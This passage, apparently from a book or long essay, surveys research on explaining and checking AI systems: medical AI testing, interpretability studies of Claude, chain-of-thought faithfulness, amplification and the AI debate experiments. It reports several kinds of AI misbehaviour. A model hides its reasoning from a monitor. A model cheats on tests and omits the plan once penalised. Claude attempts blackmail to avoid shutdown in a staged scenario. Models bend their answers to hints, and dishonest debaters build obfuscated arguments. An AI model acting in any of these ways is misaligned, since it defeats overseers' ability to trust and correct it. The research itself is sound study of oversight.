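If explanations made after the fact are this unreliable, hospitals could rely on testing instead. The philosopher Alex John London defended this view in a 2019 article. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Evidence that these drugs worked gave doctors good reason to use them. London argues that medicine should judge software the same way, by carefully testing how accurate and reliable it is at a particular task.

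He adds that a convincing explanation can do harm. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the debate, quotes two examples. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue because, in theory, this would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. Doctors also gave patients drugs after heart attacks to prevent dangerous heart rhythms, but the drugs increased deaths from those rhythms.

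The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, also in 2019, argued that for important decisions people should use models that are interpretable from the start. An explanation added to an opaque model cannot be completely faithful, she pointed out, because if it matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. The user cannot tell which cases the explanation gets wrong. She also disputed the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful items, such as age or blood pressure, a short list of rules often does as well as a complicated network. For images, her group built networks that compare parts of a new picture with stored examples and show the user which ones they matched.

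The retina is a hard case for Rudin's approach. The formula built from named features is interpretable, but its AUC of 0.78 is far below 0.97, although the two figures come from different groups of patients. Delavari and colleagues also describe a network designed to be interpretable. It identified the optic disc as the main evidence for men and the area around the fovea for women, but its makers could not say what differed in those areas. Such a design can show accurately which part of the image counted, but a doctor who has no concept for what is in that part still cannot judge it. Rudin's approach seems most useful where specialists already know the relevant signs and want to check that the software is using them.

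London's comparison with drugs is weak because aspirin is the same chemical in every hospital, while a network can behave differently with a new camera or different patients, as Korot's did. A test at one hospital is therefore weaker evidence about the next, and hospitals would have to repeat it and keep checking. They would also have to test whether the software improves care, which a test of its accuracy alone would not show. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* reports on a randomised trial with more than 93,000 chest X-rays at five English hospitals. Software flagged suspicious images so that radiologists could read them first, but patients did not get a CT scan or a diagnosis any sooner.

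Testing can also reveal racial disparities in a network's errors without explaining how the network detects race. Gichoya and colleagues recommend that developers compare a network's performance by race, sex and age, which would expose many unequal errors whatever their cause. An overall accuracy figure can hide them. If a network misses 30 per cent of cases in a group that accounts for a tenth of all cases, and 10 per cent in everyone else, it misses 12 per cent overall, close to the majority's rate.

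Such a comparison needs an independent record of who was really ill. In the calculation above, the network would look accurate if the hospital checked it against the kind of records it learned from, because those records list the missed patients as healthy. The hospital would have to use biopsies, later scans or the patients' later outcomes instead.

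## What language models say about how they reach an answer

A network that reads X-rays cannot describe to a doctor what it has detected. A language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, will usually give a fluent answer when asked how it reached a conclusion. If such answers accurately described the model's reasoning, a checker could question a superhuman system as they would a colleague. Researchers have tested their accuracy by comparing models' descriptions of their methods with the computations inside the models.

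### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the AI company Anthropic, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. Asked how it got there, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

The researchers, who work at Anthropic, found a different procedure inside the network. It ran two calculations side by side:

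- Rough size: some parts of the network registered that one number was near 36 and the other near 60, and that the sum was therefore near 92.
- Last digit: other parts registered that the numbers ended in 6 and 9, and that the sum therefore ended in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The rough estimate can be off by as much as 4 and still lead to the right answer, and the method requires no carrying.

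Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most take part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons using 30 million "features", units that are mostly inactive and often stand for one recognisable thing. For the sum, they calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the answer, dropped the weak links and grouped the features that did similar work. To see what a feature responded to, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and marked on a grid where the feature was active. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for pairs of numbers ending in 6 and 9 appears as evenly spaced dots.

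They also tested the features by changing them in the original model. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in reference lists, such as when the model predicted the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* (1959 + 36 = 1995). When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature helps to produce the last digit. But the method gave Lindsey and colleagues useful insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. They say that even in these cases, each diagram captures a small fraction of what the model does.

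The researchers attribute the mismatch between how Claude adds and how it says it adds to the way it learned. It learned to describe addition by imitating people's explanations, and it learned to add because training strengthened whatever connections produced the right number. An experienced market trader may similarly total two prices by rounding them and correcting the result, yet recite the school method when a child asks how to add. The Dreyfus brothers thought that chess experts do much the same when they state rules. But the trader did once add by the school method, and she might notice her shortcut if she talked through a sum while doing it. The study gives no evidence that Claude ever used carrying for sums like this one.

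Carrying the 1 still justifies the answer, because anyone who follows the steps can see that it must be 95. A difference between the reasoning a model gives and the reasoning it used would matter more if the model recommended refusing a loan and cited the applicant's income. That reason could be true without being enough to decide the case, so the checker would want to know whether the model had really relied on the applicant's postcode.

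### The states that a model can report

Some of what happens inside a model does reach its reports. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal states that a model is ready to put into words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer of the network, they measured how a slight change in its activity would affect the model's later output, and averaged the results over a thousand samples of text:

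J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activity at one point in the text, h_final is the last layer's activity at that point or a later one, and ∂h_final/∂h is how much h_final changes when h changes slightly. Multiplying h by J, and then by the weights the model uses to choose its words, gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. A high score means that activity like h tends to make the model write that word, now or later.

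The averaging removes effects that depend on one context. A pattern that stands for spiders may lead the model to write "eight" when answering a question about legs, but across all kinds of text it mostly makes "spider" more likely. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, and they call the part of the activity it picks out the J-space. In the middle layers, about 25 word patterns are typically active at once, which together account for less than a tenth of the variation in the network's activity.

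To find out what the J-space does, the researchers swapped one word's pattern for another's and left the rest of the activity alone.

| Task | Swap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the sport you are thinking of | soccer to rugby | "Soccer" becomes "Rugby" |
| How many legs has the animal that spins webs? | spider to ant | 8 becomes 6 |
| Name a famous author in the language of this Spanish passage | Spanish to French | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
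| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish to French | Still fluent Spanish |
| How many characters are in this line? | forties to sixties | 46 becomes 65 |
| Continue the text, breaking lines at the same width | forties to sixties | Lines break where they did before |

The swap worked less reliably in larger tests. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such as the spider question, it produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The researchers then used a separate method to find the model's whole representation of the middle step, and split it into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of cases, though it held only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 per cent of cases, and in only 6 per cent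 when the researchers also prevented that swap from altering the J-space later in the model's processing. So the J-space seems to carry most of the silent reasoning in questions of this type.

They also deleted the ten strongest J-space patterns at each point in the text. The model could still judge whether a review was positive and answer multiple-choice exam questions. But when they deleted the patterns across enough layers, it failed nearly all the questions that required a middle step it didn't write out. The damage varied with the task and the number of layers treated, so Anthropic's summary for general readers is too sweeping when it says the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

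The line-breaking test is the closest this work comes to tacit knowledge. While the model was continuing the text, no number appeared in the J-space, yet it broke its lines in about the right place. When the researchers asked for the length, the number appeared there and the model reported it. Polanyi's pianist, by contrast, plays worse when he attends to his fingers. But the model did not report how it had measured the length. Similarly, when a later Claude model worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. It did not show how the model got from 4 and 17 to 21, which may well have involved calculating the sum's rough size and last digit separately.

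The study therefore provides little evidence about how skills outside the J-space work or whether anyone could explain them, though it shows that some continue when the J-space is altered or suppressed. The lens also detects only concepts with a one-word name in the model's vocabulary, so an idea without such a name could influence an answer undetected. Some of the lens's readings made no sense to the researchers, and they cannot predict which tasks will use the J-space. They warn that a harmful habit could become automatic enough to bypass it. They tested no skill at which the model surpasses the best humans.

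A correct report does not prove that a model has observed its own workings, either. In earlier experiments at Anthropic, Jack Lindsey added the pattern for a concept to Claude's activity, and Claude could sometimes detect the change. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suspected that models detect only that something is unusual. They also tested four open models with prompts worded to push them towards a concept, without directly altering their activity. The models often reported that someone had tampered with them, even when the instructions explained the difference between tampering and prompting. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude model Lindsey used because outsiders have no access to it.

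### Training models to describe themselves

Models may describe themselves badly because nobody has trained them to do it well. Such training needs correct answers, and people do not know the true explanation of most of what a model does. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, therefore asked narrow questions that an experiment can settle. In one task, they added a line such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and asked the model whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. To find out, they ran the question with and without the hint. In another task, they replaced part of the network's activity with activity from a different sentence and asked what the model would then write.

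An answer counted as an exact match only if it was right about whether the output changed and what it changed to. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 9 per cent on the hints before training and 83 per cent after, and 5 per cent on the replaced activity before training and 64 per cent after. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 58 and 54 per cent after training on the same questions about Qwen.

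The apparent advantage of self-knowledge may simply come from similar internal structure. In a third task, trained models described what a given feature inside Llama-3.1-8B responded to, and another language model graded the descriptions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 on its own features, about the same as its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, which scored 77 on them. Qwen3-8B, a less closely related model, scored 70.

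A checker can only ask about a hint they already suspect. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, wanted models to mention such influences without being asked. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and recorded whether the answer changed and whether the model's explanation mentioned the insertion. In one illustration, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to choose whether his motive is kindness or wanting credit. A faithful explanation should mention the word "secretly" if adding it changes the answer to wanting credit, and leave it out if the answer stays the same.

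They rewarded the model for mentioning an insertion that had influenced its answer and for leaving out one that had not. They measured success by the correlation between influence and mention, which would be zero for a model that mentioned every insertion or none. Training raised the correlation from near zero to as much as 0.66. If half of the insertions influenced the answer, a model could reach that score by mentioning 83 per cent of those that did and 17 per cent of those that did not.

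A simpler kind of training, on labelled examples, taught models to recognise which insertions had changed their answers, but the models still left those insertions out of their explanations. The new habit also transferred poorly. Training on random words carried over slightly to phrases stating the user's opinion in one of the two models tested, and training on those phrases did not carry over to random words. This is a serious limitation because checkers worry most about influences that nobody thought to include in training.

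Other researchers have trained separate models to describe a network's activity in prose, without needing labelled explanations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a pattern of activity and another to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. Training rewarded more accurate reconstructions. The descriptions preserved enough information to recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activity.

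Such descriptions have already helped researchers find faulty training examples. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to people writing in English, and the descriptions suggested that it had misidentified them as Russian speakers. This led the researchers to examples in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the replies.

A description can allow a good reconstruction and still be false, because the two copies could in principle develop a private code that only looks like English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discourage this by keeping the descriptions close to ordinary writing. They still found invented details, such as the name of a king whom the original text had not mentioned, although the general theme was usually right. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, adds that even an implausible description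 is hard to call false, because nobody has an independent account of what the model's activity means.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer specific questions about another network's activity. The trained models matched or outperformed other methods at finding hidden problems in test models, but they often answer even when their confidence is low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that the confidence they state in writing is a poor guide to whether they are right, as Kahneman and Klein found with human experts.

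### When written reasoning matters

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, the chain of thought, can help produce the answer as well as report how it was reached, because the model reads the text back while working. A network runs through a fixed number of layers once for each word it writes. If a problem needs more steps in a row than the layers can perform, the model has to write down an intermediate result and continue from there. The workspace study offers some support for this account. After Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, the model did much better on school maths problems when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer at once.

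In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's answer depended on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then let the model finish. On some tasks the answer often changed, so the model must have been using the reasoning. On others, including easy science questions, the answer hardly ever changed, so it depended little on the reasoning.

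A chain of thought should be more useful to a checker when the model needs it to reach the answer. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by giving models tasks too hard to do without writing out their reasoning. They asked the models to hide part of what they were doing from a monitor that read this reasoning. The models struggled to hide it unless they had a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

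A model can also work backwards from an answer it has been given, while writing steps that look like a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down to a whole number, and mentioned that the user had got 4. Claude could not calculate the cosine without a calculator. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives exactly 4, and the researchers traced the 0.8 back to the user's suggestion. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

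Models often leave such influences out of their explanations. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always (A), which drew models towards (A) on the next question too. They reviewed 426 explanations for answers that followed this pattern, and only one mentioned it. Reasoning models, which developers train to think at length in writing, mention such influences more often but still usually omit them. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models hints and examined the cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. These results are compatible with those of Emmons and colleagues, because a model can copy a hint without any long calculation. Someone who checks a model's chain of thought is therefore more likely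 to catch an elaborate plan than a simple bias.

Even reasoning that a model needs may become hard to read. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers, which favors text that helps reach the answer, whether or not a person can follow it. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way without first showing it examples of readable reasoning, and the model mixed languages within a single chain of thought. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

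Arun Jose (2025) examined 14 reasoning models and found that most, though not the Claude models, sometimes wrote near-gibberish before giving a readable answer. When he made one model answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53 per cent. But when models tried the same question repeatedly, the less readable attempts were not correct more often, so it is unclear how much the unreadable text helps.

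Penalising a model for bad reasoning can make its written reasoning less informative. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat, for instance by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model often wrote out its plan to cheat. When the researchers penalised these passages, it learned to omit the plan but kept cheating. Developers can instead reward text that a weaker checker can follow, and a later section discusses the results of this approach.

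### How much of a network people can explain

If a model's own account is unreliable, researchers can still study the mechanism directly, as they did for addition. The most ambitious version of this work aims to reverse-engineer a network completely, as Filan hoped to do with a Go engine. It has come closest to success in very small models. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small network to add six-digit numbers and worked out the algorithm it used, which they say they fully verified. They then copied its weights into a larger network, which they trained mostly on subtraction. The larger network used the copied parts for both addition and subtraction.

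In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it had turned away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues argued that progress towards that goal had been disappointing and that researchers should start from a specific safety problem, try the simplest method first and measure whether it helps. They were influenced by their own comparison, earlier that year, of ways to detect harmful requests. Simple probes worked better on unfamiliar kinds of request than probes built on millions of extracted features.

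The workspace study shows that narrower work can be useful without a complete account of the model. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but it often wrote that the situation looked like a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-space patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly on suspecting a test.

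In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from late 2025, Leo Gao of OpenAI argued for continuing the larger programme. He wrote that people who understand a fault can repair its cause and not just its symptoms, and that researchers keep finding simpler and more faithful descriptions of what networks do. He and his colleagues had recently trained language models in which nearly all the weights were zero. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, the parts responsible were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models of similar ability. However, such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones.

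Gao's results justify continuing some of this research, but they concern tasks far simpler than those people want a superhuman system to do. For now, mechanism research offers a way to test particular suspicions about a model, such as whether it used a hint or recognised a test. Even a complete account of a model's mechanism would be more useful for checking some judgements than others. Quirke and colleagues could verify their network because addition has an exact definition. Someone who had traced every step of a lending model would know which features of an applicant it weighed and how heavily, but would still need repayment records to find out whether those weights were right.

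## Breaking intuition into steps: experts debating physics before a lay judge

A checker may not need to know how a system reached its answer if the system can supply a sound argument for it. From about 2018, several AI safety researchers hoped to supervise superhuman systems this way. The argument behind an intuitive answer might be far too long to read, so they looked for ways to judge the whole argument by reading only part of it.

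### Many small questions

In *Factored Cognition*, a talk about work at the non-profit Ought, Stuhlmüller (2018) argued that if a machine reaches its answers only through steps that people endorse, any bad result must come from a chain of endorsed steps. He called this far from a guarantee, but a better starting point than training a system on results alone. However, a machine that merely copies how people think will do no better than people.

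Paul Christiano's answer to this difficulty is amplification, in which a person works with many copies of a system and gives each a smaller question. *Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019) gives the example of a system that cannot work out on its own whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. The person asks it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water, then how much sugar does. It answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, so she can conclude that sugar is about six times as soluble.

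Working like this is slow, so a new system is then trained to give the combined answers directly. The person works with copies of the new system, and the cycle repeats. AlphaZero's policy network learns from its tree search in much the same way. If every question leads to ten smaller ones, going six levels down produces more than a million questions, but the trained system would answer the original in one go.

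Christiano wanted the assisted person to know at least as much as the system she supervises, a goal he calls universality. Roughly, an overseer is universal if someone who heard both her opinion and the system's would never have a reason to prefer the system's. Suppose a trading program buys grain because it has detected early signs of a drought. A universal overseer could find out about the drought, not just that the program recommends buying grain.

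Elizabeth Barnes, who worked with Christiano at OpenAI, discussed this goal in a 2021 interview with Filan. She said that such an overseer could ask whether a system was deceiving them and could use anything the system knew for their own purposes. She was less sure that safety requires this much. Universality also doesn't prevent failures caused by a system's ignorance, such as a robot walking off a cliff because it doesn't know what a cliff is.

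### Can small pieces add up to an insight?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that amplification could work. He set out his objections in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), and Christiano wrote replies between the paragraphs.

Yudkowsky imagined an organisation of people who each work for one day, starting with arithmetic and able to understand algebra by the evening. He asked how they could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks. The method uses how the slope of the network's error changes as its weights change, but avoids writing out the full table of these changes, called the Hessian. For a network with a million weights, that table would have a trillion entries.

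He picked this example because he knew of no simple metaphor that would explain Hessian-free optimisation well enough for an engineer to use it, in the way that thinking of acceleration helps people grasp a second derivative. He also thought that nobody without calculus was likely to invent such a metaphor. The workers might still succeed by carrying out, symbol by symbol, a program that none of them understood, but then the intelligence would be in the program rather than the workers.

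This would be a problem for safety as well as for ability. Yudkowsky cited the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The man could not use the rules to order a dish he likes, because he does not know what he is saying. Likewise, honest workers who did not understand their organisation's invention could not make sure that the organisation used it for good.

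Christiano replied that he thought harmful aims come from particular pressures during training, and that he hoped to combine weak systems without adding such pressures. He was not assuming that a system must have good aims because its parts do. He wanted to run the Hessian-free optimisation experiment, though inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He thought such organisations could manage tasks that looked even harder to him. He attributed the dispute to "the decomposability of cognitive work" and proposed to settle it with simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results.

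Yudkowsky also rejected the comparison with AlphaGo. Every game of Go ends in a win or a loss, so there is a clear measure of whether the program is improving. A group of people answering an open question has no such measure and can only settle on whatever it comes to believe. Christiano agreed that amplification could not do better than letting a person think for as long as she liked, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually. Yudkowsky accepted that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos might do well, but he was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

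Another of his examples applies to almost any attempt to check a machine's work. If a system writes a program to solve a Rubik's cube, you can run it to see that it works. It is much harder to show that the program does nothing else, such as sending phone signals by manipulating the computer's memory. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would not add hidden functions like this, but Yudkowsky thought that imitating someone perfectly is harder than exceeding their skill. People are much cleverer than pocket calculators but cannot imitate one without pen and paper. Christiano agreed that he could not rely on perfect imitation and planned to use a smarter overseer with some access to the system's internal workings. He accepted that his approach would probably fail if this proved impossible.

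In the comments, Christiano and a reader discussed how small the pieces could be. Christiano thought that 100,000 scientists each working for a week, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year, because they could divide up the possible approaches, hypotheses and observations. The reader agreed about weeks but doubted that any number of scientists with ten minutes each could do it, since nobody would have time to absorb what the others had found.

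Christiano also considered two ways the division might fail. First, a solution might need a flash of creative insight. He suggested that the group could instead run a huge search through possible solutions, and would then only have to recognise a good one. But he warned that such a powerful search might find a solution that fools the people judging it. Second, a skill might exist only in one person's brain, in a form that works only when she meets the kind of problem she trained on. He accepted that the group could not extract such a skill and would have to learn it again from the evidence.

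He did not think calculus was a skill of this kind. He argued that people can divide among themselves anything they can formalise, and that intuition only helps them reach the same conclusions faster. This is convincing for using calculus, since clerks could check a derivation line by line without understanding its point, but less so for inventing it, because there was nothing formal to divide until calculus had been invented.

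Christiano himself had described a similar difficulty in *Capability amplification*. He imagines people who have never seen calculus and have one day each to help write a very good textbook on general relativity. Perhaps none of them could understand the theory in a day, but together they must explain it correctly. He wrote that this "sounds like a hard problem".

He nevertheless predicted in the comments that good evidence for dividing such tasks fairly would arrive within one or two years. Two years later, a reader asked whether it had, and he said he didn't think so. He reported reasonable progress on some easier physics questions, though it was slower than he had hoped.

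### People who each see only a part

Ought tested the idea on volunteers and paid participants rather than wait for more capable machines. Ought (2018) describes the aim as splitting hard questions into small pieces that people can handle without knowing the big picture. In the system Stuhlmüller described, each person gets one question, a notepad and a budget for asking other people smaller questions. Each person works for only about 15 minutes, which keeps anyone from building up an understanding that isn't in the notes. People can pass on a reference to a long text, so a question can be about a whole book.

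In principle, people working like this could carry out any computer program, so they would fail at a task only if they could not come up with the right program in short stints. Stuhlmüller expected a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook to be especially hard for them. A reader who gets that far has solved many easier problems and built up concepts and a feel for what works. A group with 15 minutes each would have to put all of this in writing, and he was not sure how they could do it.

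He compared the project to the rule-based AI of earlier decades and said that Ought was trying to succeed where that approach had failed. He thought his group had an advantage because it could plan for enormous numbers of steps, most of which a trained model would eventually replace. This would not have helped the builders of MYCIN and its successors much, since their bottleneck was getting the rules out of the experts.

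By October 2019 Ought had switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of an expert's work, according to its *What we do and why* (2019). Evaluation is closer to the task of someone checking a superhuman system, who receives a finished answer and has to judge it. Christiano thought judging an answer was probably only superficially easier than solving the problem. A group that can reliably evaluate arguments can also use that ability to build them.

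The next experiment, in Ought (2020), used short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant judged one step of an argument and saw neither the review nor the other steps. Without any supporting argument, participants' verdicts were no better than chance. With one or two layers of supporting argument, their combined verdicts were better than chance under a range of scoring rules, because people noticed implausible steps in the arguments for false claims.

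So people who see only fragments can catch some bad arguments. Ought called its analysis exploratory and acknowledged weaknesses in the method. The task also required only ordinary reading, so the result is little evidence about arguments that depend on expert knowledge. Longer arguments would be harder to judge, since even a careful participant sometimes rejects a sound step. If each sound step has a 5 per cent chance of being rejected, and one rejection is enough to reject the whole argument, a sound argument of 20 steps will fail 64 per cent of the time.

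### Physicists, laypeople and the rules of debate

Splitting a question among people is also laborious to organise. As Barnes told Filan, a tree of 30 questions needs 30 people if none of them is to see the whole. A debate needs only two debaters and a judge, because it follows a single path through the tree. Suppose every claim in an argument rests on two smaller claims, for 20 levels. The bottom level then contains about a million claims, but a debate reaches one of them in only 20 steps. An opponent who knows where the mistakes are will steer the debate towards one, so if she finds none, the judge has some reason to trust the claims that the debate didn't examine.

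In 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of this idea with people. The debaters, who stood in for the superhuman system, knew a good deal of physics and had studied the problems in advance. The judges were online workers who knew much less. Many of the first judges were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the researchers began requiring new judges to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected people who could follow an argument but could not solve the problems themselves.

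The physics problems were sometimes ambiguous. To avoid disputes over wording, the researchers appointed someone who knew about as much physics as a judge to say what a question meant, without seeing the debate. They then had debaters try to win by any means the rules allowed, and changed the rules when dishonesty helped them win.

In free discussion, when the honest debater pointed out a flaw, the dishonest debater changed the subject or claimed that the real flaw was in her argument. A judge who knows no physics cannot tell which accusation to follow up. The new rules therefore required each side to list its claims, and one was examined in the next round. A debater could give up a small part of their score to choose which one. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is will regain those points when she reaches it. A dishonest debater keeps losing points because an honest argument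 has no real mistake for him to find.

Another trick relied on ambiguous words. One problem asked how the water level changes when icebergs with different things inside them melt. A debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air bubble inside it in one part of his argument, and only the ice in another. Each part sounded reasonable to someone who did not see the two together.

The researchers dealt with this through cross-examination. They could save a copy of an AI debater at the moment it makes a statement and question the copy later. The copy does not know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it cannot pick the more convenient meaning. The researchers could not copy a human debater, but they could bring in a teammate who had read the debate only up to that statement.

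Debaters also needed a way to state how sure they were. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true. If the estimate closer to the outcome wins, a debater who says 99.99 per cent will beat an honest one who says 98 per cent in 98 cases out of 100. The researchers switched to a score based on the logarithm of the probability each debater gave to the actual outcome. The overconfident debater then gains about 0.02 points on the honest one when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. On average he loses nearly 0.09 points per claim, so debaters score better by giving their honest estimates.

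Another change let debaters challenge whether a set of claims supported the answer, because true claims can add up to a misleading impression. And because some claims are neither clearly true nor clearly false, a further change had judges compare two answers to a question instead of calling one of them true.

### An error that nobody can find

All of this works only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often produce an "obfuscated argument", in which the honest debater doesn't know where the mistake is. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither can say which.

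They use RSA-2048 to illustrate the problem. It is a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two large primes, which nobody has published. In the example debate, the question is whether the number has any prime factors smaller than itself, and the honest debater says it does. She cites a standard test that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors, and offers a proof that the test works.

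The dishonest debater says that it has none and chooses some large number X. He makes two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

If both were true, they would prove his case, except that X itself might be a factor, which anyone can check by division. The honest debater knows that at least one is false, but if X is well chosen, she cannot tell which to attack. If she could always tell whether there was a factor smaller than X, she could find the smaller prime by halving the range about a thousand times, and so break a code that nobody is known to have broken.

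She can only tell the judge that the dishonest debater's argument must contain a mistake somewhere, because her own is sound. But he can also claim that her proof contains an error that is too hard to find. As the debate goes into finer detail, every step of her argument that the judge checks turns out to be right, and so does nearly every step of his, since the false one is hidden among so many others. The judge sees two complicated arguments, each with an opponent who insists that something in it is wrong.

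Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would defeat a real debate. The proof behind the test is fairly short, and looking for a mistake in it is far easier than factoring the number. The honest debater could explain this to the judge, who could then take the failure to find an error in her proof as evidence that it has none. A judge could also reject arguments that depend on a famously hard calculation.

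The physics arguments worried them more because they had no such obvious mark. For problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, the researchers wrote dishonest arguments and saw no easy way to find the flaw except to examine every claim. A judge could not simply reject long arguments, because the honest ones were long too. When the researchers tried to write out honest arguments for two problems, they had listed about 30 claims for one of them before they were halfway through. Where the debaters finally disagreed, one might put the probability of a claim at nearly 100 per cent and the other at 96. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have to be at least 99 per cent sure, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask.

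The evidence for this is informal. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly demonstrated the problem by experiment. They had constructed several such arguments, examined them and concluded that people could get good at making them. They had not systematically asked other experts to find the flaws, and they published no figures on how often judges were deceived. They did show that repairing the rules had not been enough, and the RSA example gives a clear reason to expect trouble wherever finding an error takes more computation than a debater has. Earlier mathematical results in favour of debate had assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real system has.

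Amplification has the same weakness. A person may split a question into smaller ones that sound sensible but the system cannot answer. According to a comment under the report, telling such a split from a good one sometimes requires going through the whole tree of questions.

### Why physicists could not simply explain

The debaters in these tests were rightly confident about the physics but could not support their views with an argument that a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano consider this normal for experts.

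Part of the explanation is that experts' concepts shorten their arguments. Suppose a ball slides without friction down a curved slope from a height h. A physicist using the idea of energy can immediately say that its speed at the bottom is √(2gh), whatever the shape of the slope, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. From a height of 5 metres, that is about 10 metres per second. A judge who does not accept the idea of energy would have to follow the forces along every stretch of the curve.

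In this case, the physicist could teach the judge about energy and prove that it is conserved. She would find it harder to justify her sense of when to use the idea. Before working out a new problem, she may feel that one approach will be clean and another will get messy, because she has solved hundreds of problems and remembers roughly how they went.

A debater can take advantage of this with an obfuscated argument. Its steps do not correspond to the concepts the expert uses to solve the problem, so those concepts do not help her find the false step. Even if she is right that she would have noticed any mistake in an honest argument, she may be unable to convince the judge that her opponent would have noticed it too. A machine whose concepts no human shares could have the same difficulty in a more extreme form.

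One of several remedies suggested by readers of the report was to let the honest debater start a new debate about whether her opponent's argument was obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano had thought of this as the obvious next step, but the debater might have to defend a feeling, such as that an argument about forces is needlessly complicated when one about energy would do. Barnes told Filan that she might recognise a fishy argument in mechanics, but that in quantum physics, which she doesn't know, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

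Another reader proposed that each debater write out a complete argument beforehand, in language the judge understands, so that the opponent could quote contradictions or unsupported statements from it. One of the researchers replied that this works and is close to how they would run a debate in practice. But it only covers questions whose full argument is short enough to write down, and they had hoped to cover more.

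A third reader objected that people with different worldviews rarely disagree over a single faulty step, since each of their beliefs supports the others. This fairly describes many political and religious arguments, but it does not explain the physics debates, where both sides knew the right answer and still could not find the error.

### Learning when to trust a pattern

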